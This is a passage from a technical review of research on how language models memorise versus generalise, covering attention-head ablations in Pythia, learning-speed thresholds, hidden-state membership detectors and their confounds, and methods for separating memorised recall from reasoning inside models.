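Memorised passages influenced the whole of Pythia-1B, most strongly in the lower layers. Self-alignment came mostly from the MLPs, where it was about twice as high as for the controls. Other data overwrote the recited passages mainly in the lowest four layers.

But when Eichin and colleagues set the weights of one attention head in the first layer to zero, the model could reproduce only 5 of the recited passages and 1 of the recollected ones. The head resembles the one that Stoehr and colleagues found in a small GPT-Neo model.

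The two results are compatible, because a head can be necessary for recall without storing the text. The MLPs may store many passages while recall of all of them depends on the same early computation. Some evidence supports such a shared computation. Until about training step 20,000, training on one recited passage also tended to lower the loss on others, mainly through the lower attention layers.

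Zeroing the head also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25, so the average probability of the correct token fell by roughly 22%. Some of the lost recall may therefore reflect general damage, which especially affects word-for-word reproduction. In a more selective test, the researchers zeroed only the 0.002% of non-embedding weights that contributed most to memorisation. This also stopped the recall but changed the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. They chose the weights using the same passages on which they tested recall, so it is unclear whether other memorised text depends on these weights too.

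The single head mattered only in models with up to 1 billion parameters. In models with 1.4 billion or more, the researchers found no head with a similar effect, though they searched only the three attention layers where the passages' updates were most alike. They suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism.

### When memorising and generalising compete

Work on in-context learning, a model's ability to use new information in a prompt without changing its weights, shows more directly what determines the order. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, gave a one-layer transformer 100 items with their labels, followed by one of those items without its label. The network could look up the label in the prompt, which also works for new items, or store every item's label in its weights.

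The network memorised the labels when the training data had far fewer than about 10,000 different items, and learned to look them up when there were far more. Near that threshold, a run could end in either solution, depending on its random starting weights.

Nguyen and Reddy propose that the threshold depends on how fast the network memorises compared with how fast it learns to look labels up, rather than on how much it can memorise. In their simplified model, the MLP memorises, the attention head looks labels up, and the network adds their outputs together. The remaining error drives the head's learning, so the head learns at a rate proportional to the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, which starts at 0.5. Once memorisation has cut this to 0.05, the head learns only a tenth as fast. If the MLP finishes memorising first, the head never learns to look labels up.

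Adding more items slows the MLP down but not the head. In separate experiments, the time an MLP needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7, while the theory predicts that the head's learning time grows in proportion to prompt length. The threshold should therefore grow as prompt length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41. The MLPs could also memorise up to 50,000 items given enough time, so limited capacity can't explain a threshold near 10,000 items.

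A network that first learns to look labels up may still memorise them later. In some runs, Nguyen and Reddy applied stronger regularisation to the attention head than to the MLP. As the MLP slowly memorised the labels, the head's contribution became less useful, regularisation shrank it, and accuracy on new items fell back to chance. This is the reverse of grokking, in which weight decay removes the memorised solution.

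Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a second threshold that does seem to depend on capacity. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The network can generalise by estimating the table from the sequence it is given, or memorise by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's stored table. Memorising here means storing the process rather than particular sequences, so the network can still predict new sequences from the same chains.

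| Number of training chains | What the network learns after an early stage of counting states |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It generalises first and memorises later |
| Above about 7,000 | It generalises and does not go on to memorise |

Gibson and colleagues also identified the circuit each network uses. The generalising network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and bases its prediction on what followed them. The memorising network averages information over the whole sequence into one vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by a different chain, the network made predictions for that chain instead.

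To test whether the lower threshold depends on learning speed, they slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the network's architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct, because no experiment can show that a network would never memorise if training continued. They estimated the threshold from how quickly the delay before memorisation grew with the number of chains. A second estimate, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

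### What the order depends on

These experiments suggest that the order depends partly on how many training examples support the same rule. With more arithmetic pairs or more chains, memorising them all takes longer, while learning the rule takes about as long as before or less. The task also matters because only some rules are useful when partly learned. Even a rough representation of what cats look like improves an image classifier's predictions, but the clock algorithm needs several parts to fit together, which gives the network time to memorise first.

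Regularisation also affects whether a network learns a second solution after the first has fitted the training data. Nanda and colleagues' network went on to learn the rule because strong weight decay still favoured that solution when almost no error was left. In Nguyen and Reddy's standard setting, weight decay was negligible, and a network that had memorised the labels never learned to look them up.

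Model size clearly affects how much a model can memorise, but its effect on whether memorising or generalising comes first is less certain. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the tables lowered the upper threshold about tenfold. A larger network could therefore go on to memorise data on which a smaller one would only generalise. In Pythia, overwriting was weaker in larger models, which would help them keep what they memorise. But Eichin and colleagues' results contradict an earlier finding that larger models also memorise faster.

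A language model learns many rules and passages at once, so memorising and generalising need not happen in a single order. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected passages were the fastest-growing share of memorised text for most of training. About 86% of the way through, memorised passages that follow a repeating or counting pattern suddenly became more common. They suspect the model had only then learned to continue more complex patterns, long after memorising many other passages word for word.

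## Telling seen or memorised text from hidden states (2024–2026)

A language model may process a familiar passage differently from an unfamiliar one. Since 2024, several groups have trained detectors to find that difference in the model's hidden states. This could help researchers who have only the finished model and can't see how its loss on a passage changed during training.

Some of these detectors are meant to detect text that the model can reproduce, while others are meant to detect members, the texts in its training data, whether or not it can reproduce them. A detector that works for one target can fail on the other, since a model may be unable to reproduce an article it saw once but able to continue a number series it never saw.

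### Building a detector

Researchers can use ordinary probing to detect either seen or memorised text. They collect two groups of comparable texts, such as memorised and unmemorised speeches, train a probe on the hidden states at each layer, and test it on other texts. To get one vector per text, they can take the last token's hidden state or average the hidden states of all tokens.

A probe must be tested on texts it was not trained on. A hidden state may consist of 2,048 numbers, and with only a few hundred texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which probes for other properties, describes some typical precautions. It compresses the 2,048 numbers to 16, divides the data into five parts, and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. It also rescales the numbers using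 only the training parts, so that no information about the test texts leaks into the probe.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A threshold low enough to catch all three members would also flag the non-member that scored 0.7.

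### Neurons that respond to memorised passages

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested Pythia-1B on texts such as famous speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes to find ones it could reproduce. Slonski kept 100 for which the model predicted the correct words with very high confidence, and matched each with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorised. Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorised, taking at most 100 from any one text.

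Slonski then ranked the neurons by how well their activations separated the two groups:

d = (mean activation on memorised tokens − mean activation on other tokens) / standard deviation within the groups

Many MLP neurons had a d of 1 or more, and a single neuron in layer 10 could label the tokens with 99% accuracy. Slonski used another neuron in that layer to label a much larger collection of ordinary text, about 400 million tokens, and kept only runs of at least 10 tokens on which the activation stayed on one side of a threshold. This yielded a million tokens of each kind, and probes trained on them reached 99.9% accuracy.

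That figure mostly measures how well a probe can reproduce the neuron's labels, and keeping only long runs removed many of the doubtful cases. Another weakness, which Slonski points out, is that the memorised passages came largely from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the other passages could be any kind of text, so a probe might succeed by recognising the kind of text. Accuracy was also near 100% on a smaller set in which both groups came from the same kinds of source. This is better evidence, although Slonski doesn't say whether these texts were separate from the ones used to choose the neuron.

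Texts of the same kind can still differ in style. Slonski, for example, compares the opening of the Gettysburg Address with a modern speech about spending time with one's family. A detector could tell these speeches apart by their language without detecting any memorisation.

Another of Slonski's experiments suggests that this is a real danger in the early layers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the probe at layer 5 gave unmemorised speeches an average of 14.3. When Slonski put "Here is a passage from the Bible" in front of them, the average rose to 58.4. With the same sentence in front, the average at layer 15 was only 2.2, so the later layers were much less affected. Putting five memorised speeches in front of an unmemorised one still had an effect at layer 15, where the reading was 25.1 on the first 20 tokens, even though the model's predictions hardly changed.

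The probe can also give a low reading for a text the model has stored. When the prompt included five exact copies of a memorised speech before the speech itself, the reading at layer 15 fell from 98.6 to 40.8, while a separate probe for repetition rose to 100. The model could copy the speech from the prompt, but its weights hadn't changed. The probe therefore seems to detect how the model is producing its predictions at that moment, not whether the text is in the weights.

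The detector might also respond to confidence, since Slonski chose the memorised texts partly by how confidently the model predicted them. One number in the residual stream separated memorised tokens from others, but it also had a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top guess. When choosing a neuron for labelling, Slonski therefore included repeated text, recalled facts and simple patterns among the unmemorised examples. The model is often confident on these too, so a neuron that responded only to confidence would have failed.

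To look for false alarms, Slonski read 1,000 passages that the probe had classified as memorised although the model predicted them badly on average. About 79% had only a few badly predicted tokens, often because a website had inserted different names into a standard text. Slonski counts these as memorised. Another 18% were calls to action, such as "Click here to", or disclaimers, which Slonski does not count as truly memorised. A new probe, trained partly to predict the model's loss, gave the misclassified tokens an average score of 0.27 instead of 0.91. Because the loss is computed from the model's outputs, this probe is less independent of them than the original.

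### Using every layer to detect members

Each of Slonski's probes uses one layer. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) combined measurements from all the layers to detect members. They recorded how confident the model's provisional predictions were, how narrowly its attention heads focused, how much the hidden states changed from one layer to the next, and several other properties. For Pythia-1B this gave 2,085 numbers per text. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on these numbers and tested it on texts left out of the forest's training.

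They tested seven models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-Neo and LLaMA families. Four of the data sets in the table come from the Pile, each with 1,000 members from its training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set. The other two, WikiMIA and BookMIA, contain Wikipedia articles and extracts from books. The table compares the method's AUROC on Pythia-6.9B with that of the simple loss test and the best of the nine rival methods.

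| Data set | Features from all layers | Loss test | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Pile) | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| PubMed Central (Pile) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Hacker News (Pile) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GitHub (Pile) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| WikiMIA | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| BookMIA | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The first three rows stand out because Hayes and colleagues' output tests, on other models and data, had reached at most about 0.70 after one pass through the training data. Hidden states may contain more information about membership than outputs do. Makhija and colleagues found some support for this when they used the features of one layer at a time. The middle layers gave the highest AUROC, and the final layer did worse. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say the signal grows stronger in deeper layers. *AttenMIA* (2026), which builds a detector from attention patterns,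 also reports a clearer separation between members and non-members in deeper layers.

The random forest may also have learned differences between the texts themselves. Makhija and colleagues do not rule this out, because they do not report how well a classifier could do using the text alone. The Pile's training and test sets should be similar, but the benchmark's developers had removed non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Members cannot be filtered this way, so standardised texts may have been more common among them.

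Makhija and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that limited the overlap to 20%, and the AUROC for Pythia-6.9B on GitHub rose from 0.77 to 0.85. They take this to mean that membership is easier to detect when non-members share less text with the training data. But code that shares little with a huge collection of other code is probably unusual, so a classifier might recognise it from the text alone.

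An experiment with altered texts counts against the simplest version of this objection. The benchmark includes copies of its texts in which another model has replaced about 15% of the words. For Pythia-1B, the detector recognised only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia members. If it had relied on topic alone, it should still have recognised most of them. However, the replaced words may have made the texts harder to predict, which would lower the model's confidence whether or not it had seen the originals.

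### Differences between the texts themselves

Hayes and colleagues objected that earlier output tests may only distinguish older writing from newer, and this objection also applies to tests that use hidden states. In WikiMIA, the members are from before 2017 and the non-members from after 2023.

A classifier given only the text can show how serious the problem is. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) trained such classifiers on several data sets. On WikiMIA-24, a later version of WikiMIA, the text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.999, slightly above the best published result for a method that uses the model. A perfect score on this data set is therefore no evidence that a detector has found anything in the model. On WikiMIA-hard, where the seen and unseen texts differ less obviously, the text-only classifier reached only 0.577, compared with 0.640 for the best published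 method.

Dai and colleagues used this harder version, which they took from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), to probe Qwen2-7B. They also probed Tulu3, an open model, using two sources of its post-training data, which is the data used to turn a language model into an assistant. The non-members for Tulu3 were texts that the developers had left out of training, taken from the same two sources.

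| Model and texts | Highest AUROC of a probe | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Wikipedia | 0.78 | About 20 |
| Tulu3, Aya (instructions in many languages) | 0.553 | Second to last |
| Tulu3, WildChat (conversations with a chatbot) | 0.605 | Second to last |

Dai and colleagues count a probe as informative only if it beats a text-only classifier and a probe trained on shuffled labels stays at chance. On the Wikipedia texts, the probe did much better than the text-only classifier, which used word frequencies and other surface statistics. But a hidden state in a model with 7 billion parameters contains far more information about a text than its word frequencies do, and it may well reflect the text's date even if no single word reveals it. The probe may therefore have detected dates rather than membership. This is hard to rule out because the probe was strongest on the one data set in which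 members and non-members differed in date.

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe detects membership or date. If a probe does well on shuffled labels, it must be overfitting or test data must have leaked into its training. But if all the members date from 2016 and all the non-members from 2024, shuffling breaks the labels' link to date as well as to membership, so the shuffled probe will be at chance whichever of them the real probe detects.

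A stricter test would train the same kind of probe on another model that had seen neither group of texts. If that probe also reached 0.78, it would have to be detecting a difference between the texts themselves. Dai and colleagues do not report such a test for the Wikipedia data.

Another solution is to match the texts beforehand. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLMo-Detect* for the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They chose members and non-members from the same sources and matched them in vocabulary, total length and, where possible, date and quality. A text-only classifier then had an average AUROC of 0.50. They tested 18 membership methods, which used the model's outputs or fine-tuned the model but did not use its hidden states. The best reached an AUROC of only 0.68.

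When Shi and colleagues used unmatched members instead, the AUROC of one method changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss test but fell by 0.31 for a test that adjusts the loss for how compressible the text is. Poorly matched texts can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

They also tested whether detectors trained on labelled examples work on a new kind of text. The best one had an AUROC of 0.68 when trained and tested on the same source, but 0.61 when trained on the other eight sources, so some of what it learned was evidently specific to the data set. Makhija and colleagues' detector could have the same weakness, because they trained it on labelled examples and tested it on other texts from the same collection. Nobody appears to have published results for a hidden-state detector on the matched OLMo texts.

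### What a hidden state contains and what the model uses

Dai and colleagues avoided many of these problems in their main experiments by comparing the same texts before and after training. They also had the probe predict the next token of a text, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem, instead of "member" or "non-member". This let them separate the information in a hidden state from what the model's own output step can extract from it.

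Both of their scores use the loss on the correct next token, which is −ln p if a predictor gives that token probability p. The starting point is a predictor that knows only how common each token is in the data. The decodable information D at a layer is

D = average of (loss using token frequencies − loss of a linear probe on the hidden state)

The used information U replaces the probe with the model's own final decoding step, applied to the same hidden state:

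U = average of (loss using token frequencies − loss of the model's decoding step)

Suppose the correct next token is "7", which makes up 2% of the tokens. A probe at layer 15 gives it a probability of 20%, and the model's decoding step gives it 10%. Then D = ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and U = ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 nats. The gap of 0.69 is information that a probe can find at layer 15 but the model's decoding step can't yet extract. In the models, D was positive from the early layers, while U started below zero and caught up in later layers.

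Neither score measures membership, since a good model can predict much of a solution it has never seen. Dai and colleagues therefore calculated how much each score changed during training for members and for non-members, and took the difference:

member-specific change = average change for members − average change for non-members

For example, the used information might develop like this:

| | U before training | U after training | Change |
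|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Non-members | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The member-specific change is −0.3 − (−0.5) = +0.2. The model got worse on both groups, but less so on the members. The calculation compares only the changes, so the result can't be due to the members' initial advantage of 0.1.

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B on mathematics competition problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the written solutions token by token, with two reinforcement-learning methods designed to expose members. These reward the model for reconstructing a text, which should be easier if it has seen the text before. Both methods started from a model that had already been fine-tuned once on the members.

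Supervised fine-tuning raised both scores for members relative to non-members, and this effect grew with the number of passes through the data. Reinforcement learning mainly changed U, lowering it for both groups by up to 0.83 nats in the later layers, but less for members. With the stronger of the two methods, the change in U at the final layer was 0.18 nats higher for members than for non-members on one set of problems and 0.20 nats higher on the other. A difference of 0.20 nats means that the typical probability of a correct token ended up about 22% higher for members than if their U had changed by the same amount as non-members'. D showed no comparable change.

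Dai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly affects how the model uses information about the members, not how much of it the hidden states contain. But D is only a lower bound on that amount, because a linear probe may miss information stored nonlinearly. The experiments were also small, with only 16 members and 16 non-members per run for one set of problems, so a modest change in D could easily have gone unnoticed.

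To find where the effect arises, they used activation patching between the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning. The effect was absent at layer 8 for both sets of problems. By layer 20 it was present for one set, but the result for the other was inconclusive.

An ordinary membership probe would not have detected any of this. On one of the sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across the layers of the original model and from 0.30 to 0.55 after supervised fine-tuning, while the simple loss test reached 0.61 on the fine-tuned model. This shows that a detector that uses hidden states is not automatically better than one that uses outputs. The hidden states may still have contained traces of membership, since values as low as 0.29 suggest that the probe was unreliable with so few texts.

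### Members without a trace in the loss

Developers now often train models on problems without showing them the written solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B this way on 640 problems, including 64 from the MATH-500 test set, and left another 64 from that set out of training as non-members. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the written solutions.

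After two passes of supervised fine-tuning, the loss test on the written solutions detected members with an AUROC of 0.908. After two passes of reinforcement learning, its AUROC was 0.494, no better than guessing. The model's loss on the solutions had risen by 0.56 nats, but equally for members and non-members. The member-specific changes in the deeper layers were also close to zero, at +0.002 for D and +0.028 for U, compared with +0.042 and +0.182 after supervised fine-tuning.

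The model's accuracy did differ between members and non-members after training. Before training, it succeeded on 14.1% of its attempts at the members and 13.2% at the non-members. Afterwards, it succeeded on 17.0% and 8.8%, a gap of 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). The result needs repeating with more problems, because the interval extends nearly to zero and much of the gap comes from the model getting worse on the non-members. If the result holds up, training on a problem can affect how well a model solves it without making the written solution any easier to detect, so a test for memorised solutions would miss this kind of exposure.

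## Whether the two can be separated inside a model (2023–2026)

A model may recall memorised text with separate parts or with the same parts it uses for everything else. The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove a phone number or a copyrighted chapter from a model, because separate parts can be removed without affecting the rest, while removing parts the model also uses to generalise may do wider damage. Even a perfect detector of memorised text would not show whether those parts are separate or shared.

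A small network can use the same hidden layer to memorise or to generalise. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks to compress artificial inputs into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Each input combined a few features from a long list. Networks with little training data represented the individual examples, while networks with plenty represented the features, which also let them reconstruct new inputs. A language model trains on some texts thousands of times and on others only once, so it presumably represents both individual examples and general features.

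### Neurons that differ between the two

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models that sometimes memorised and sometimes generalised on almost the same input. In one task, the model is told that Rose and Vicky are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, then asked for Vicky's colour. It can infer "crimson", but the training data also linked each name to particular colours, so it may answer "red" from memory. In the other task, the model adds four numbers, but when the last two are one of ten particular pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training data give an arbitrary code instead of the sum.

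They trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, stopping when each model showed both behaviours. They then reordered the statements in a prompt, or swapped the first two numbers of a sum, and kept the pairs of prompts on which the model memorised once and generalised once. For each neuron they computed

mean difference = average activation when generalising − average activation when memorising

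A "neuron" here is one of the numbers in the hidden state after a layer's MLP. The differences were small in early layers and larger in later ones. Classifiers trained on individual layers to predict which behaviour would follow also did better in later layers.

To test whether these neurons affect the answer, the researchers picked the ones whose activations correlated best with the behaviour and shifted each by a multiple of its mean difference. The table shows how often this switched the model to the other behaviour.

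| Model and task | Memorising → generalising | Generalising → memorising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2, sums | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2, colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2, sums | 92.3% | 66.7% |

The same neurons still worked, somewhat less reliably, when Huang, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA again with a different random seed. Across tasks, they worked better in one direction than the other. Neurons chosen using the sums task switched 65.9% of memorised colours to inferred ones, but neurons chosen using the colours task switched only 15.4% of memorised codes to sums. If the model had one general switch between memorising and generalising, the neurons should have transferred in both directions.

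The control experiment is also weaker than it looks. When randomly chosen neurons were shifted, the model never gave either the memorised or the inferred answer. The random shifts ranged up to the largest shift in the real intervention, so they may have been too big. A control that disturbed the model less would better show whether only the selected neurons can switch it between memorised and inferred answers.

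In the sums, the two behaviours also produce different kinds of output, a code or digits. The activity of neurons in the last layers may differ because they are preparing a code or digits, however the model selected which to produce. The colour task avoids this problem because both answers are colours.

The LLaMA experiment shows clearly that steering a memory is different from finding where the model stores it. Huang, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, called adapters. They put adapters only in the attention layers, so only those adapters could store the arbitrary codes, which did not exist before fine-tuning. Yet the researchers steered the model through activations recorded after the MLPs, whose weights had not changed. They found that the differences between the two behaviours came mostly from the original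 weights and concluded that the signals originated in pre-training. But the frozen weights may just amplify a small difference that the adapters create.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

A model trained to show two behaviours may develop a difference that ordinary models don't have. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in four families of existing models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, just before the model starts to answer, and computed

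direction = average hidden state on reasoning questions − average hidden state on recall questions

The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems, and the recall questions included factual ones, such as what the capital of the USA is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored every question in a benchmark that mixes both kinds, from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning). Questions whose hidden states lay further along the direction tended to have higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 in a LLaMA model and 0.75 in a Mistral one. Programming tasks, which need both, fell near the middle.

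Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model answered. They report that this improved performance on both reasoning and recall questions. They used opposite signs for the two kinds of question and tuned the strength on separate questions. The intervention therefore gave the model information about the kind of question, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had been using the wrong mechanism before.

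The labels also describe the questions, not how the model answers them. A model that has memorised a popular mathematics problem and its solution may answer from memory, but the problem still counts as a reasoning question because GPT-4o scored only the question. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as failing to generalise to altered problems, but their direction comes from a contrast between mathematics and general knowledge, among other subjects. These subjects are much easier to separate along a line than memorisation and generalisation are.

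Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, ran 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length through Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. A single direction in the model's hidden states classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, but a classifier that used only the words in the question got 96%, just 15 fewer of the 400 questions. Hong and colleagues point out that their direction holds across languages, subjects and question formats, so word choice alone is unlikely to explain it. But it may still reflect the type of task.

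Nabi also compared the small model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The direction still separated the questions perfectly in that version, but it differed from the original direction by an average of about 63 degrees. A developer who found the direction once and kept using it during further training might therefore be steering the model with an outdated direction. This is a single comparison between two small models, and Nabi did not carry out the training, so other differences between the models could have contributed.

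Switching off parts of the model would be a more direct test. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that disabling "recall" components lowered accuracy on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%, while disabling "reasoning" components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. If this held up, it would be strong evidence that recall and reasoning depend on separate parts of the model. But there were only 30 prompts of each kind, so 15% is about four or five prompts. The abstract places recall in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones, but the paper lists the reasoning layers as 1, 2 and 18 out of 28. One of the reasoning prompts asks which continent Paris is in, which a model can easily answer from memory.

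### Weight components that few texts share

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, took a different approach and divided up a model's weights. They did not need to teach the model two behaviours or sort questions by type. Their method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, for a small change in a given direction,

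rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

Moving the weights by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, compared with 0.005 in a direction with a curvature of 1. Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorised examples, since a small change to the right weights can make the model lose an example it stored exactly.

Merullo and colleagues realised that the relationship reverses when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for 999 other texts, so its average is 0.1. A second direction serves a grammatical rule that all 1,000 texts use and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. The first direction is much sharper for the memorised passage but flatter on average. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove what only a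 few texts use.

Computing the curvature for every combination of weights in a large model is impossible in practice, because the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of weights. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. Record the activations that enter the matrix and the gradients of the loss at its output.
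2. Find the main patterns v₁, v₂, … in the activations and give each a strength μ, which is high if the pattern is common and strong. Do the same for the gradients, with patterns u₁, u₂, … and strengths λ.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of patterns. The component for uᵢ and vⱼ responds to pattern vⱼ in the input and produces pattern uᵢ in the output. Its approximate curvature is λᵢ × μⱼ.
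4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If the gradient patterns have strengths of 4 and 1 and the activation patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60% of that total, the researcher retains only the first component.

Merullo and colleagues applied this edit at 60% to MLP matrices in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They tested it on memorised passages from the training data, with 64 tokens of prompt and 48 of continuation, and on famous quotations that the model could finish. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of each set exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

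| Type of task | Accuracy kept after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, so general damage might explain part of the lost recall. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, because another method raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.59, and the model still completed 60% of the quotations. That method searches for individual weights to remove, using a list of passages to forget, and the quotations were not on that list.

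It is less clear that curvature is essential. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, a standard method that uses only the weights, not activations or gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter model it did almost as well as the curvature method, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations at a slightly lower perplexity. In a smaller model, the curvature method had a clearer advantage on quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6%. Neither method needs examples of memorised text to calculate which components to remove, but the researchers used such examples to choose the layers.

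The damage to mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On one benchmark, its score on difficult mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score barely changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised small sums, or that precise calculation may rely on specialised weights rarely used for anything else.

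The second possibility limits what the method can establish, because a component's average curvature depends on how much ordinary text relies on it, and even a perfectly general rule may have little effect on most text. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only five frequencies to get every sum right. If a large model had a similarly specialised circuit for arithmetic, the edit could remove it along with the memorised passages. Sorting by curvature may separate widely used components from rarely used ones more reliably than it separates general rules from memorised text.

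The results on factual recall also fit this reading. The edit hardly affected some common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. The model presumably stores both kinds, but the first probably comes up more often in its training data. Merullo and colleagues ranked the kinds of fact using results from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the link with frequency is approximate.

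They also trained an image classifier with false labels on 10% of its training pictures. After the edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these pictures their false label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently kept much of what it needed to recognise the mislabelled pictures, even while giving them the wrong labels.

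### Memorised answers that depend on reasoning

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how a rule and its exceptions can coexist in this way. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks with known solution steps. One was to add two four-digit numbers. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. For instance, the training data gave 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473.

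The models first learned the rule and gave the right answers even to questions whose training answers were wrong. Later they memorised those wrong answers, while still answering new questions almost perfectly. Du and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might recognise a memorised question and skip the calculation, or it might do the calculation and then replace the result.

To find out, they applied the model's final decoding step to the hidden states at each layer. In the second-to-last layer of the addition model, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the memorised wrong sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model had therefore computed at least part of the right answer before replacing it with the memorised one. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern when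 they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the sums. The pattern also resembles the drift of falsely labelled examples that Dankers and Titov observed.

Computing the right answer doesn't prove that the memory depends on it, so Du and colleagues compared the circuits for new and memorised questions, each a set of connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered, and measured how well a circuit preserved the score for the right output:

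faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with disrupted activations) / (normal score − score with disrupted activations)

If the normal score is 10 and disrupting the activations lowers it to 2, a circuit that scores 9.92 has a faithfulness of 0.99. At this level of faithfulness, the circuits for new questions were mostly contained in the circuits for memorised ones. Du and colleagues concluded that memorisation builds on the mechanism for generalising.

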